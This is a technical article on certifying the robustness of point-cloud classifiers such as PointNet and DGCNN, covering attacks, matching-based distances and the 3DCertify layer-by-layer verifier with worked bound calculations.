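# Certified robustness of point-cloud classifiers: specialised verifiers compared with randomized smoothing

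## Point clouds, their classifiers and robustness certificates

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from an object's surface. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that assigns such a set a label, such as "chair" or "airplane". Moving the points by amounts too small for a person to notice can change the label. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given cloud, no shift up to a stated size will change it. Verifiers produce such proofs by computing bounds through the layers of one kind of network. Smoothing methods instead treat the network as a black box, and either add noise to the input or take votes over parts of it.

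Lidar scanners, which measure distance with laser pulses, and depth cameras deliver their raw data as point clouds. Programs also create point clouds by sampling points from the surfaces of computer-aided design (CAD) models. Self-driving cars and robots work with point clouds.

A computer stores a cloud of N points as an N×3 matrix, with one row per point. The order of the rows carries no meaning, so a chair sampled at 1,024 points has 1,024! equivalent matrices, a number with 2,640 digits. A classifier should give all of them the same label, a property called permutation invariance. Ordinary image networks lack it because they expect data on a regular grid. One early workaround was to convert the cloud into a 3D grid of cells, but Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* that this uses a lot of memory and loses fine detail.

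### PointNet

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved the ordering problem with a network that works on the raw points. It first applies one and the same small network to every point separately, turning three coordinates into 1,024 features through layers of width 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024. Next comes a global max pool: for each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps only the largest value that any point attains. A maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, so neither does the resulting vector. Dense layers of width 512 and 256 then turn this vector into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label. In symbols,

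$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\gamma\big(\max_i h(x_i)\big),$$

where $h$ is the shared network, the maximum runs over the points separately for each feature, and $\gamma$ stands for the dense layers.

Simpler fixes are less accurate than max pooling. On ModelNet40, the standard benchmark, a network that received the points in sorted order reached 45.0% accuracy, against 87.1% with max pooling. Sorting fails because no ordering of points in several dimensions is stable when the points move slightly. Averaging the features instead of taking their maximum gives 83.8%. That gap matters for certification because averaging, unlike taking the maximum, is a linear operation, which a verifier can handle exactly.

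The max pool also means that few points decide the label. Each of the 1,024 features takes its value from some point, so the whole output depends on at most 1,024 points, and usually fewer, which Qi and colleagues call the critical points. Deleting half of a cloud at random lowered their network's accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. But an adversary can choose which points to attack, and Alonso, Li and Li (2026) observe in *Beyond Defenses* that moving the critical points can shift the output a great deal.

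The full PointNet also has two T-Nets, each a miniature PointNet that takes the whole cloud as input and predicts a matrix. The first T-Net multiplies every point by a 3×3 matrix, which is meant to bring the object into a standard pose. The second multiplies each point's features by a 64×64 matrix partway through the shared network. A penalty during training keeps this second matrix close to orthogonal, so that the multiplication loses no information. Adding both T-Nets raises accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%.

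The T-Nets add two points of accuracy, but they also change the certification problem. When the input points move, the predicted matrix changes too, so the layer multiplies two uncertain quantities. For this reason, Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) certified a PointNet without T-Nets in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) set out to include the T-Nets, which they call JANet (joint alignment network). "PointNet" in a table of certified results can therefore mean a network with or without T-Nets.

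### DGCNN and later architectures

PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it has no direct way to describe local shape. The Dynamic Graph CNN (DGCNN) of Wang and colleagues adds one. For each point $x_i$, it finds the 20 nearest neighbours $x_j$, passes each pair $(x_i,\;x_j-x_i)$ through a small shared network, and takes the maximum over the neighbours to get a new feature vector for the point. The classifier stacks four such layers and joins their outputs, then pools over all points and applies dense layers, as PointNet does. Its output, like PointNet's, does not depend on the order of the points.

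DGCNN is called "dynamic" because it recomputes the neighbour graph after each layer, using distances between feature vectors rather than between positions in space. Points on opposite legs of a table can therefore become neighbours in a deep layer. Recomputing the graph raises accuracy on ModelNet40 by about 0.7 percentage points, to 92.9%, but it also makes the network harder to analyse. A tiny shift can swap one neighbour for another, and the change carries over into the next layer's graph. A method that tracks values through the layers would have to cover every graph that an allowed shift could produce.

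PointNet++ applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods and keeps fewer points at each successive layer. Unlike DGCNN, it chooses neighbourhoods by the points' positions in space. CurveNet refines how layers gather local features. Point transformers use self-attention, in which the network computes from the data how much weight each point gives to others. All these designs have similar accuracy. In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) measured 90.1% for PointNet, 92.5% for DGCNN, 92.8% for both PointNet++ and a point transformer, and 93.2% for CurveNet.

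All of these figures come from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes of man-made objects, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. The usual procedure samples 1,024 points from each surface, centres them and scales them into a sphere of radius 1, so a shift of 0.01 is roughly 1% of the object's size. But the PointDP experiments scale objects into a cube with edges of length 2, and Lorenz and colleagues run most of their experiments on clouds of 64 points, so the same ε may not describe the same problem in two papers.

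### Attacks, and defences that did not last

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, took 250 test clouds from ten classes and tried to shift each cloud's points so that PointNet would return each of the nine other labels. All 2,250 attempts succeeded. The average shift had a Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared changes of all coordinates) of 0.30. A shift of that size, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by less than 0.01.

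Many of the defences that followed were later broken. An early one, DUP-Net, removes points that lie far from their neighbours and then uses a second network to refill the cloud. It kept 84.5% accuracy under the attack its designers had used, which targeted the classifier without the defence. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) computed the attack through the whole pipeline, and accuracy fell to 0%. The outlier filter has no usable gradient for such an attack to follow, so they treated it as a fixed mask at each step.

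In 2020, Sun and colleagues still trusted adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. Two years later the PointDP paper, with the same first author, reported that standard adversarial training had a similar flaw on point clouds, where attacks that work without the model's gradients cut its accuracy to about 10%. PointDP cleans the input with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, and it kept 75.9% accuracy on average, again measured against a chosen list of attacks.

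*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) presents an attack that outperforms earlier ones. *PWAVEP* (2026) notes that outlier removal has become much less effective as attacks have evolved, and Alonso and colleagues still call point-cloud classifiers "highly fragile".

This pattern arises because the attacker can adapt after the defence is fixed, and because a failed attack shows only that one search among infinitely many possible shifts found nothing. Attacks can put an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, but a lower limit requires a proof.

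### What a certificate guarantees

Take a classifier $f$, a cloud $X$ and a distance $d$ between clouds. A certificate of size ε is a proof that

$$f(X')=f(X)\quad\text{for every } X' \text{ with } d(X,X')\le\varepsilon .$$

A robustness certificate applies to one input and shows that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. An input's certified radius is the largest ε that a method can prove for it.

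The size of a perturbation means little unless we know which distance measures it. Verifiers often work with point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations, in which every coordinate of every point may move by up to ε. Gaussian smoothing normally uses the Frobenius distance, which gives all the points one shared budget. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue for measuring the distance only after aligning the two clouds as closely as possible. If aligning them means matching their points one to one, this gives the correspondence distance.

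A method is sound if it never certifies an input that some allowed perturbation would cause the network to misclassify. It is complete if it certifies every input for which no such perturbation exists. Soundness makes a certificate a proof, and methods give up completeness for speed. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, as Mu and colleagues note, so its worst-case running time is likely to grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Lorenz and colleagues judge point-cloud models too complex for it. Practical verifiers therefore compute a region that is certain to contain all possible outputs but may be too large. If the whole region lies within one label, the certificate holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may still be robust.

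This slack is the main complaint against certificates. Sun and colleagues dismissed them in 2020, arguing that a lower bound on robustness often does not help in real-world contexts. The complaint is reasonable when the bound is far below the true radius, which can be checked by comparing the bound with attacks. For any input, the true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found, so a narrow gap between those two means the certificate is useful.

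Guarantees also differ in their certainty. A deterministic guarantee always holds. A probabilistic guarantee relies on random samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a wrong certificate, with a small probability that the user sets in advance. A correct certificate covers every allowed perturbation, so this probability is not the share of perturbations that can change the prediction.

### Two ways of reporting results

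Some papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies at a fixed perturbation size. Others report the average certified radius, which can rank methods differently. Suppose every cloud in a test set is classified correctly, and one method certifies all of them up to 0.01 and no further, while another certifies half of them up to 0.04 and the rest not at all. The second method has twice the average radius (0.02 against 0.01), but its certified accuracy at size 0.01 is only 50%, against 100% for the first. If misclassified inputs count as radius zero, the average radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against size, so it can be calculated from the curve, but the curve can't be recovered from it.

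Certified percentages also depend on the denominator. Lorenz and colleagues report the certified share of correctly classified objects only. One of their networks has 77.6% accuracy and a certified share of 91.4% at ε = 0.01, so its certified accuracy, as defined above, is about 71%. Mu and colleagues also start from correctly classified clouds and use binary search to find the largest certifiable ε for each. An average of these radii therefore excludes the clouds that the classifier gets wrong.

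### Verifiers and smoothing

A verifier starts from the set of allowed inputs and computes bounds, layer by layer, on the values the network can produce. It needs the weights and a sound rule for each type of layer, commonly a linear relaxation, which encloses a nonlinear layer between two linear functions. The guarantee is deterministic and applies to the original network, but a new kind of layer needs a new rule, and the bounds can loosen with each layer. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, called the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of the cloud. It returns the most frequent label, and a theorem converts the margin of that vote into a certified radius. The same method works for PointNet, DGCNN and a point transformer. The certificate is usually probabilistic and applies to the smoothed classifier, whose accuracy can differ from the original network's,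 and each prediction takes many runs of the base classifier.

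## From a fixed order of points to matched points

A certificate covers every cloud within some distance of the given one, and the Frobenius distance is an awkward choice for this. It compares two matrices row by row, although the order of the rows carries no meaning. Take a cloud of two points and a perturbed version of it:

$$X=\{(0,0,0),\,(1,0,0)\},\qquad X'=\{(1,0,0),\,(0.1,0,0)\}.$$

Row by row, the first point moves by 1 and the second by 0.9, so the Frobenius distance is $\sqrt{1^2+0.9^2}\approx 1.35$. But both clouds contain the point (1,0,0), and their other points are only 0.1 apart, so swapping the rows of $X'$ reduces the distance to 0.1. A Frobenius certificate of radius 0.2 therefore does not by itself cover $X'$, even though an attacker can produce $X'$ by moving one point by 0.1 and reordering the points.

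Raising the radius to 1.35 would not solve the problem, because the larger ball would also contain clouds whose points really have moved that far, and some of those should get a different label.

### Three requirements on a distance

Schuchardt and colleagues start from the symmetries of the task, meaning changes to the input that leave the object the same. These changes form a group $G$: doing one after another gives a third, and each has an inverse. For point-cloud classification, $G$ contains the $N!$ reorderings of the rows. Write $g\bullet X$ for the cloud that we get by applying the change $g$ to $X$. Given an ordinary distance $d$, they look for a new distance $\hat d$ that meets three requirements:

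1. Symmetries do not affect it: $\hat d(X,g\bullet X')=\hat d(X,X')$ for every $g$ in $G$.
2. Clouds that were close stay close: $\hat d(X,X')\le d(X,X')$.
3. It is the largest function that meets the first two requirements. Without this, a function that is zero everywhere would qualify.

Exactly one function meets all three:

$$\hat d(X,X')=\min_{g\in G} d(X,\,g\bullet X').$$

The first two requirements give $\hat d(X,X')=\hat d(X,g\bullet X')\le d(X,g\bullet X')$ for every $g$, so $\hat d$ cannot exceed the minimum of $d(X,g\bullet X')$ over $g$. This minimum meets the first requirement because applying a symmetry to $X'$ only reorders the group elements over which it is taken. It meets the second because the group contains the identity. It is therefore the largest function that meets both requirements.

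Schuchardt and colleagues call this the action-induced distance. They claim to have justified using such distances to define robustness, but not to have invented them. They assume that applying the same symmetry to both clouds leaves $d$ unchanged, which is true of the Frobenius distance under reordering, rotation and translation.

With reorderings as the group and the Frobenius distance as $d$, the formula gives the correspondence distance,

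$$d_{\text{corr}}(X,X')=\min_{P}\lVert X-PX'\rVert_F ,$$

where $P$ runs over all permutation matrices. Adding rotations $R$ and translations $t$ gives the registration distance,

$$d_{\text{reg}}(X,X')=\min_{P,R,t}\lVert X-P(X'R^{\top}+\mathbf 1t^{\top})\rVert_F .$$

In the example, the correspondence distance is 0.1, and the registration distance is smaller. The two points are 1 apart in $X$ and 0.9 apart in $X'$, so after we align the centres, each point is 0.05 from its partner. The registration distance is therefore $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$.

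Choosing the group requires knowing the symmetries of the task. A rotation-invariant distance may suit images of cell nuclei, but it would make a handwritten 6 equal to a 9. Schuchardt and colleagues use only reorderings for classification on ModelNet40. They use the registration distance for the task of predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms, where the predicted forces should rotate with the molecule, so their definition of robustness undoes the symmetry on the output before comparing predictions.

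### Why ordinary certificates carry over

If the classifier has the same symmetries as the task, certification never requires computing the new distance. Finding the best matching between two clouds is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, but a certificate has to cover infinitely many clouds. For graphs, the same construction gives the graph edit distance, which is NP-hard to compute even for a single pair.

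Suppose that $f$ is permutation-invariant and that $f(Z)=f(X)$ for every $Z$ with $\lVert X-Z\rVert_F\le\varepsilon$. Take any $X'$ with $d_{\text{corr}}(X,X')\le\varepsilon$, and let $P$ be a permutation that achieves the minimum. Then $\lVert X-PX'\rVert_F\le\varepsilon$, so the certificate gives $f(PX')=f(X)$. Since reordering does not change the output of $f$, $f(X')=f(PX')=f(X)$.

The converse also holds, because the correspondence distance never exceeds the Frobenius distance. A permutation-invariant classifier therefore has the same true robust radius under both distances. The proof applies to certificates from both verifiers and smoothing, provided that the smoothed classifier is itself invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, had already shown that a certified region of any shape extends to all its copies under the model's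 symmetries. The 2023 paper explains why the larger region is desirable.

The same argument applies to attacks. If an attack on an invariant classifier succeeds with the cloud $X'$, it also succeeds with the reordered cloud $PX'$, which may be closer to $X$ row by row. So we should match the points again before comparing the attack's size with a certified radius. This can only reduce the attack's size and narrow the gap between the two bounds.

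The last step of the proof fails without invariance. Consider a classifier that returns "A" if the first coordinate of the first row is below 0.5 and "B" otherwise. It returns "A" on the cloud $X$ above, and no change of Frobenius size up to 0.49 alters that output. But it returns "B" on $X'$, which is at correspondence distance 0.1 from $X$, and on $X$ with its rows swapped, which is at correspondence distance zero. The certificate of radius 0.49 is correct for the Frobenius distance, but the classifier has no robustness at $X$ under the correspondence distance.

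The same condition applies to rotations, but PointNet's T-Net is not guaranteed to bring every rotated copy of an object into exactly the same pose. A norm certificate for PointNet therefore carries over to the correspondence distance but not to the registration distance.

### Whether real classifiers are exactly invariant

Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be equivariant in principle but not in practice, for instance when software interpolates a rotated image. They consider this irrelevant for point clouds, where equivariant models are standard. Their view is right for PointNet, mostly right for DGCNN, and doubtful for networks that sample points during the forward pass.

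PointNet's max pool gives the same result for any order of the points, even in floating-point arithmetic, where a sum can depend on the order of its terms. The T-Nets also use max pooling, so they predict the same matrix for every order.

DGCNN's graph construction is permutation-invariant, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) list it in *3D-Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks*, unless two candidates for a point's twentieth and last neighbour are exactly the same distance away. Software may then choose between them by row number, which depends on the order of the points. Such ties are rare, but a deterministic certificate has to hold for every cloud in its region, including those with ties. Breaking ties by the candidates' coordinates or features would remove the problem. Gaussian smoothing largely avoids it, since exact ties between the positions of noisy points have probability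 zero and so cannot change the vote.

PointNet++ is a harder case. It thins out the cloud by farthest-point sampling, which begins with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. *PointNet++* made the method popular, and *RadiusFPS* (2026) still counts it among the most standard sampling algorithms for point-cloud networks. The result depends on the starting point, so the method is not permutation-invariant, as *Modeling Point Clouds with Self-Attention and Gumbel Subset Sampling* (2019) points out. Shen and colleagues agree, and say the same of the ball query, which PointNet++ uses to collect neighbours within a fixed radius.

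How much this matters depends on how the software picks the starting point. If it always takes the first row, the classifier depends on the order of the points, and the proof above does not apply. According to *PSNet* (2022), the starting point is often random, which makes the results unstable. The same cloud can then get different labels on different runs, so a certificate for its label has no clear meaning.

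Smoothing can accommodate a random starting point if the software draws a new one uniformly for each noisy copy. The draw then becomes part of the noise, and its distribution does not depend on the row order. A fixed random seed would bring the dependence back, because it selects the same row number every time. Shen and colleagues propose starting from the centroid of the cloud, a fix that needs no smoothing.

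### Budgets per point and for the whole cloud

The proof works for any certified set, not only for Frobenius balls, but the sets in the literature differ greatly in size. A whole-cloud budget $r$ limits the Frobenius norm of the shift, so one point may move by the full distance $r$ if the others stay fixed. A per-point budget $\rho$ lets every point move a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$, independently of the others. Point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε form a box of half-width ε.

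A certificate for one of these sets implies a certificate for another if the other fits inside it. The table gives the largest sizes that always fit:

| Certified set | Whole-cloud budget | Per-point budget | Box half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cloud ball of radius $r$ | $r$ | $r/\sqrt N$ | $r/\sqrt{3N}$ |
| Per-point balls of radius $\rho$ | $\rho$ | $\rho$ | $\rho/\sqrt3$ |
| Box of half-width $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

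The bottom row shows how poorly the sets match. A box of half-width ε contains shifts of Frobenius size up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{3N}$, at its corners. But the largest Frobenius ball inside it has radius only ε, because a larger ball would let a single coordinate move by more than ε. For 1,024 points, $\sqrt{3N}$ is about 55.4, so a box certificate at ε = 0.01 covers some shifts of size about 0.55 but guarantees a whole-cloud radius of only 0.01. A whole-cloud certificate of radius about 0.55 is much stronger, because it covers the entire box and many other shifts.

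The conversion also depends on the number of points. With 64 points, the corners of the same box are only 0.14 from its centre, so a box certificate at ε = 0.01 covers much less total movement than it does with 1,024 points.

Matching works with every kind of budget. For a permutation-invariant classifier, a box certificate covers every cloud whose points we can pair one to one with the original points so that paired points differ by at most ε in each coordinate. Schuchardt and colleagues also allow a separate budget for each point and a budget for the whole cloud.

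It is easy to confuse per-point and whole-cloud budgets when a verifier computes its bounds. Suppose the verifier has found a linear lower bound $c+\sum_i a_i\cdot\delta_i$ on the margin between two class scores, where $\delta_i$ is the shift of point $i$. The most that an attacker can lower this bound is

$$r\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lVert a_i\rVert_2^2}\ \text{ (whole cloud)},\qquad \rho\textstyle\sum_i\lVert a_i\rVert_2\ \text{ (per point)},\qquad \varepsilon\sum_i\lVert a_i\rVert_1\ \text{ (box)}.$$

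At equal radii, the per-point loss can be up to $\sqrt N$ times the whole-cloud loss, which is 32 times for 1,024 points. The ratio is largest when all the $a_i$ have the same length.

Mu and colleagues describe their perturbations point by point, with a ball of radius ε around each point. However, their formula for the bounds takes a single norm over the coefficients of all points together, which gives the worst case when ε limits the perturbation of the whole cloud. The two limits are equivalent for ℓ∞ perturbations. For Euclidean perturbations, the formula as printed is valid only for the whole-cloud limit, and treating ε as a per-point limit could overstate the guarantee by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$.

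### Hausdorff and Chamfer distance

Attackers often measure their perturbations without a one-to-one matching. When Xiang and colleagues added new points to a cloud, the two matrices no longer had the same number of rows, so they compared each adversarial point with its nearest original point. The largest of these distances gives a Hausdorff distance and their average a Chamfer distance. Definitions vary in whether they square the distances and whether they look in both directions. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) uses unsquared distances and takes the larger of the two directions. For clouds $X$ and $Y$ with $N$ and $M$ points, this gives

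$$d_H=\max\Big\{\max_i\min_j\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert,\ \max_j\min_i\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\Big\},$$

$$d_C=\max\Big\{\tfrac1N\sum_i\min_j\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert,\ \tfrac1M\sum_j\min_i\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance is more sensitive to outliers than the Chamfer distance. If one point out of 1,024 moves 0.5 away from the surface, the Hausdorff distance is about 0.5, but the Chamfer distance is only about 0.0005. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) adds a Hausdorff term to its attack for this reason. It also notes that the Chamfer distance violates the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a metric.

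The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances ignore the order of the points, so minimising over reorderings leaves them unchanged, and they fit into the framework of Schuchardt and colleagues without modification. But they allow many points in one cloud to be matched to the same point in the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be two positions at distance 1, and consider the clouds $\{a,a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,b\}$. Every point in each cloud coincides with a point in the other, so both distances are zero. A one-to-one matching has to pair one copy of $a$ with a copy of $b$, so the correspondence distance is 1.

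For clouds of equal size, the Hausdorff distance is never larger than the correspondence distance, and the Chamfer distance is never larger than the correspondence distance divided by $\sqrt N$. A certificate for all clouds within Hausdorff distance $r$ would also cover correspondence distance $r$. A certificate for correspondence distance carries over to Hausdorff distance only when the Hausdorff distance is tiny. Let $s$ be the smallest gap between two points of $X$. If $Y$ has the same number of points and lies within a Hausdorff distance $h<s/2$, no point of $Y$ can be within $h$ of two points of $X$, so the nearest partners form a one-to-one matching and the correspondence distance is at most $h\sqrt N$. But among 1,024 random points on a sphere of radius 1, the closest two are typically less than 0.003 apart, so this argument gives a Hausdorff guarantee of only about 0.001, however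 large the certified correspondence radius.

The difference matters most when points slide along a surface. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) prefers the Chamfer distance to ordinary norms because norms do not encourage such shifts, which leave the shape intact. An extreme case is two independent samples of 1,024 random points from the same sphere. The Chamfer distance, which here is the average distance from a point to the nearest point in the other sample, is about 0.055. The correspondence distance is at least about 2, far more than the 0.30 that the attack of Xiang and colleagues needed on average. A certificate based on matching can protect against small errors in the measured points, but not against a second scan of the same object.

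PointNet's scores do not depend on how many points share a position, because duplicates do not change a maximum. It returns the same scores for $\{a,a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,b\}$. Suppose a verifier finds lower and upper limits for each feature over a ball of radius $\rho$ around each point, and the network has no T-Nets. If $Y$ is within Hausdorff distance $\rho$ of $X$, every point of $Y$ lies in one of the balls, so no pooled feature exceeds its largest upper limit. Every ball also contains a point of $Y$, so no pooled feature falls below its largest lower limit. The same limits hold for one-to-one shifts of size $\rho$. A certificate that uses only these limits therefore covers the whole Hausdorff ball, including clouds with more or fewer points. This argument does not automatically extend to linear relaxations, which are usually tighter because they also track how the features of one point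 vary together.

*On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) offers another way to obtain a Hausdorff guarantee. It proves that when one set of $d$-dimensional vectors is replaced by another, the output of max pooling changes by at most $\sqrt d$ times the Hausdorff distance between the sets. Multiplying this factor by the Lipschitz constants of the layers before and after the pooling bounds how much the network's scores can change per unit of Hausdorff distance between the input clouds. On ModelNet40 the bounds held for all 4,950 pairs of clouds tested, but they were very loose for max pooling, so certificates derived from them would probably cover only small perturbations.

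Their experiments also tested adding a single distant point to each test cloud, a change that no one-to-one certificate covers. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points for a network with max pooling and by 2.0 points for one with average pooling.

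## 3DCertify: bounding PointNet layer by layer

A Lipschitz constant must hold for every cloud, which is one reason the bounds derived from it are loose. A verifier needs bounds only for one cloud and its allowed shifts. 3DCertify, by Lorenz and colleagues, was the first verifier for point-cloud models. It certifies PointNet without T-Nets, which linear relaxations could not bound efficiently at the time. Most of its method comes from DeepPoly, a verifier for ordinary feedforward and convolutional networks that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. 3DCertify adds a better rule for bounding the global max pool. It can also certify robustness to rotation, twisting and other deformations by first enclosing the moved points between linear functions of the angle or other parameter.

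### Two lines around each ReLU

For point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations, the verifier starts from a box with one interval for each of the 3N coordinates. It can represent PointNet's linear layers exactly, because a weighted sum is already a linear function of its inputs. It can also represent batch normalisation exactly, because after training this only rescales and shifts each feature. The ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, and the max pool are nonlinear, so the verifier has to approximate them.

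Suppose the verifier knows that the input $v$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$, the output equals $v$, and if $u\le 0$, it is zero. Both cases are exact. If the interval contains numbers of both signs, DeepPoly encloses the output between two lines:

$$\lambda v\;\le\;\max(0,v)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l},\qquad \lambda\in\{0,1\}.$$

The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the interval. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line within the interval. Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and DeepPoly minimises the area between the two lines by choosing λ = 0 when $u\le -l$ and λ = 1 otherwise.

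Keeping both lower lines would give tighter bounds, but a later neuron that adds up $p$ such outputs could then have $2^p$ different lower bounds. DeepPoly avoids this by allowing only one lower and one upper line per neuron. Many papers call a mathematically identical method CROWN, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

### A small network with numbers

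Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=x_1+x_2, & a_2&=x_1-x_2, & h_i&=\max(0,a_i),\\
b_1&=h_1+h_2, & b_2&=h_1-h_2, & g_i&=\max(0,b_i),\\
s_1&=g_1+g_2+1, & s_2&=g_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The task is to prove that the score $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$ for every input in the box.

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so the ReLU rule gives $0\le h_i\le \tfrac12 a_i+1$. Now take the upper limit of $b_1$. Each $h_i$ is at most 2, so simply adding the limits gives $b_1\le 4$. DeepPoly inserts the lines instead of the limits:

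$$b_1\;\le\;\tfrac12a_1+\tfrac12a_2+2\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

The bound is lower because $x_2$ raises $a_1$ and lowers $a_2$ by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. This technique is called back-substitution. To bound an expression from above, the verifier replaces each variable with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then substitutes the ends of the box. Lower bounds work the same way with the lines exchanged. The upper bound on $b_1$ is still not exact, since the true maximum is 2.

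The same steps show that $b_1$ is never negative, so $g_1=b_1$ exactly, and that $g_2$ lies between 0 and 2. Hence $s_1$ is at least 1 and $s_2$ is at most 2. These two facts prove nothing about which score is larger, because they allow a difference of −1. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes back from there:

$$s_1-s_2=(g_1+g_2+1)-g_2=g_1+1\ge 1.$$

The uncertain term $g_2$ cancels, and the certificate holds. On ModelNet40, the verifier bounds 39 such differences, one for each wrong class, and every lower bound must be positive. If any is not, the result is inconclusive.

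A real PointNet requires the same calculations for many more neurons. Its shared layers have 1,344 neurons per point, or about 86,000 ReLUs before the pool for a cloud of 64 points and about 1.4 million for 1,024 points. The weights are the same for every point, but the coordinates differ, so each point needs its own intervals. In a general network with $L$ layers of at most $n$ neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of $n^2L$ operations. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other's bounds, so their bounds can be computed in parallel. Singh and colleagues also made DeepPoly sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas in some earlier verifiers a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof.

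### Why the max pool is the hard layer

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ now stand for the values of one feature at the N points, with limits $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$, and let $y=\max_i x_i$ be the pooled feature. If one input's lower limit is above every other input's upper limit, that input always wins, and $y$ equals it. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses

$$x_j\;\le\;y\;\le\;\max_i u_i ,$$

where $j$ is the input with the largest lower limit. The lower bound still refers to a particular point, but the upper bound is a constant.

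The constant is the smallest one that the intervals allow, but it cuts the connection between the pooled feature and the points, so back-substitution stops there and no further terms can cancel. Image networks pool over a handful of neighbouring values, whereas each pool in PointNet has as many inputs as the cloud has points, and the class scores depend on the cloud only through the 1,024 pooled features. Lorenz and colleagues measured the average gap between DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds after each layer and found that it widened sharply at the max pool.

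A verifier does better to give the maximum its own rule than to rewrite it with a ReLU as $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, because the rewriting can loosen the bound. Take $x_1$ between −1 and 0.25 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The largest possible maximum is 1, but the upper line for this ReLU gives a limit of about 1.14. Other rewritings have the same defect. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers so that relaxations of single neurons find the exact output range on every box.

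### The convex-hull bound

Lorenz and colleagues explain their rule with the same two intervals, $x_1\in[-1,0.25]$ and $x_2\in[0,1]$. Neither input is always the larger one. 3DCertify considers all triples $(x_1,x_2,y)$ that can occur and computes their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Two planes bound this shape from above:

$$y\le 0.25+0.75\,x_2,\qquad y\le 0.2+0.2\,x_1+x_2 .$$

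DeepPoly allows only one upper bound, so 3DCertify keeps the plane with the smaller maximum over the box. Here that is $y\le 0.25+0.75\,x_2$, whose maximum is 1, compared with 1.25 for the other plane. The bound holds because $x_1$ never exceeds 0.25, so $y$ is at most $\max(x_2,0.25)$. This function is convex in $x_2$, so between 0 and 1 it never rises above the line $0.25+0.75\,x_2$, which joins its end values, 0.25 and 1.

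The new bound still allows $y$ to reach 1, so it is no better than the constant if all we want is the range of $y$. The gain comes with back-substitution. Other pooled features can depend on the same point, so a later expression may contain, say, $y-x_2$. With the constant, its upper limit is $1-0=1$. With the line, it is

$$0.25+0.75\,x_2-x_2=0.25-0.25\,x_2\le 0.25,$$

which is the true maximum.

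How much the line helps depends on how far apart the upper limits are. For two inputs with $u_2>u_1>l_2$, the argument above gives

$$y\;\le\;u_1+\frac{u_2-u_1}{u_2-l_2}\,(x_2-l_2).$$

If $u_1$ is close to $u_2$, the slope is close to zero, and the bound is hardly better than DeepPoly's constant. Such near ties should be common in dense clouds, where neighbouring points have similar features.

Lorenz and colleagues list their new relaxation as "provably more precise" than earlier ones, but when describing the method they concede that theory cannot always establish the advantage, and they rely on experiments instead. One obstacle to a general proof is the way DeepPoly chooses a lower line for each ReLU. It picks the line that gives the smaller area, which is not always the better one for bounding the final score difference, and tighter limits after the pool can switch a later ReLU from one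 line to the other.

### Groups of up to ten inputs

3DCertify computes hulls with the double description method, which represents a shape by both its corners and its faces and converts between the two. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a single hull over 1,024 points is infeasible. Lorenz and colleagues instead divide the inputs into groups of up to ten, bound the maximum of each group, and then apply the same rule to the group maxima. With groups of eight, a cloud of 64 points needs nine hulls per feature, eight for the groups and one for their maxima, or up to 9,216 hulls for all 1,024 features. A cloud of 1,024 points needs four rounds, which reduce the inputs to 128, 16, 2 and 1.

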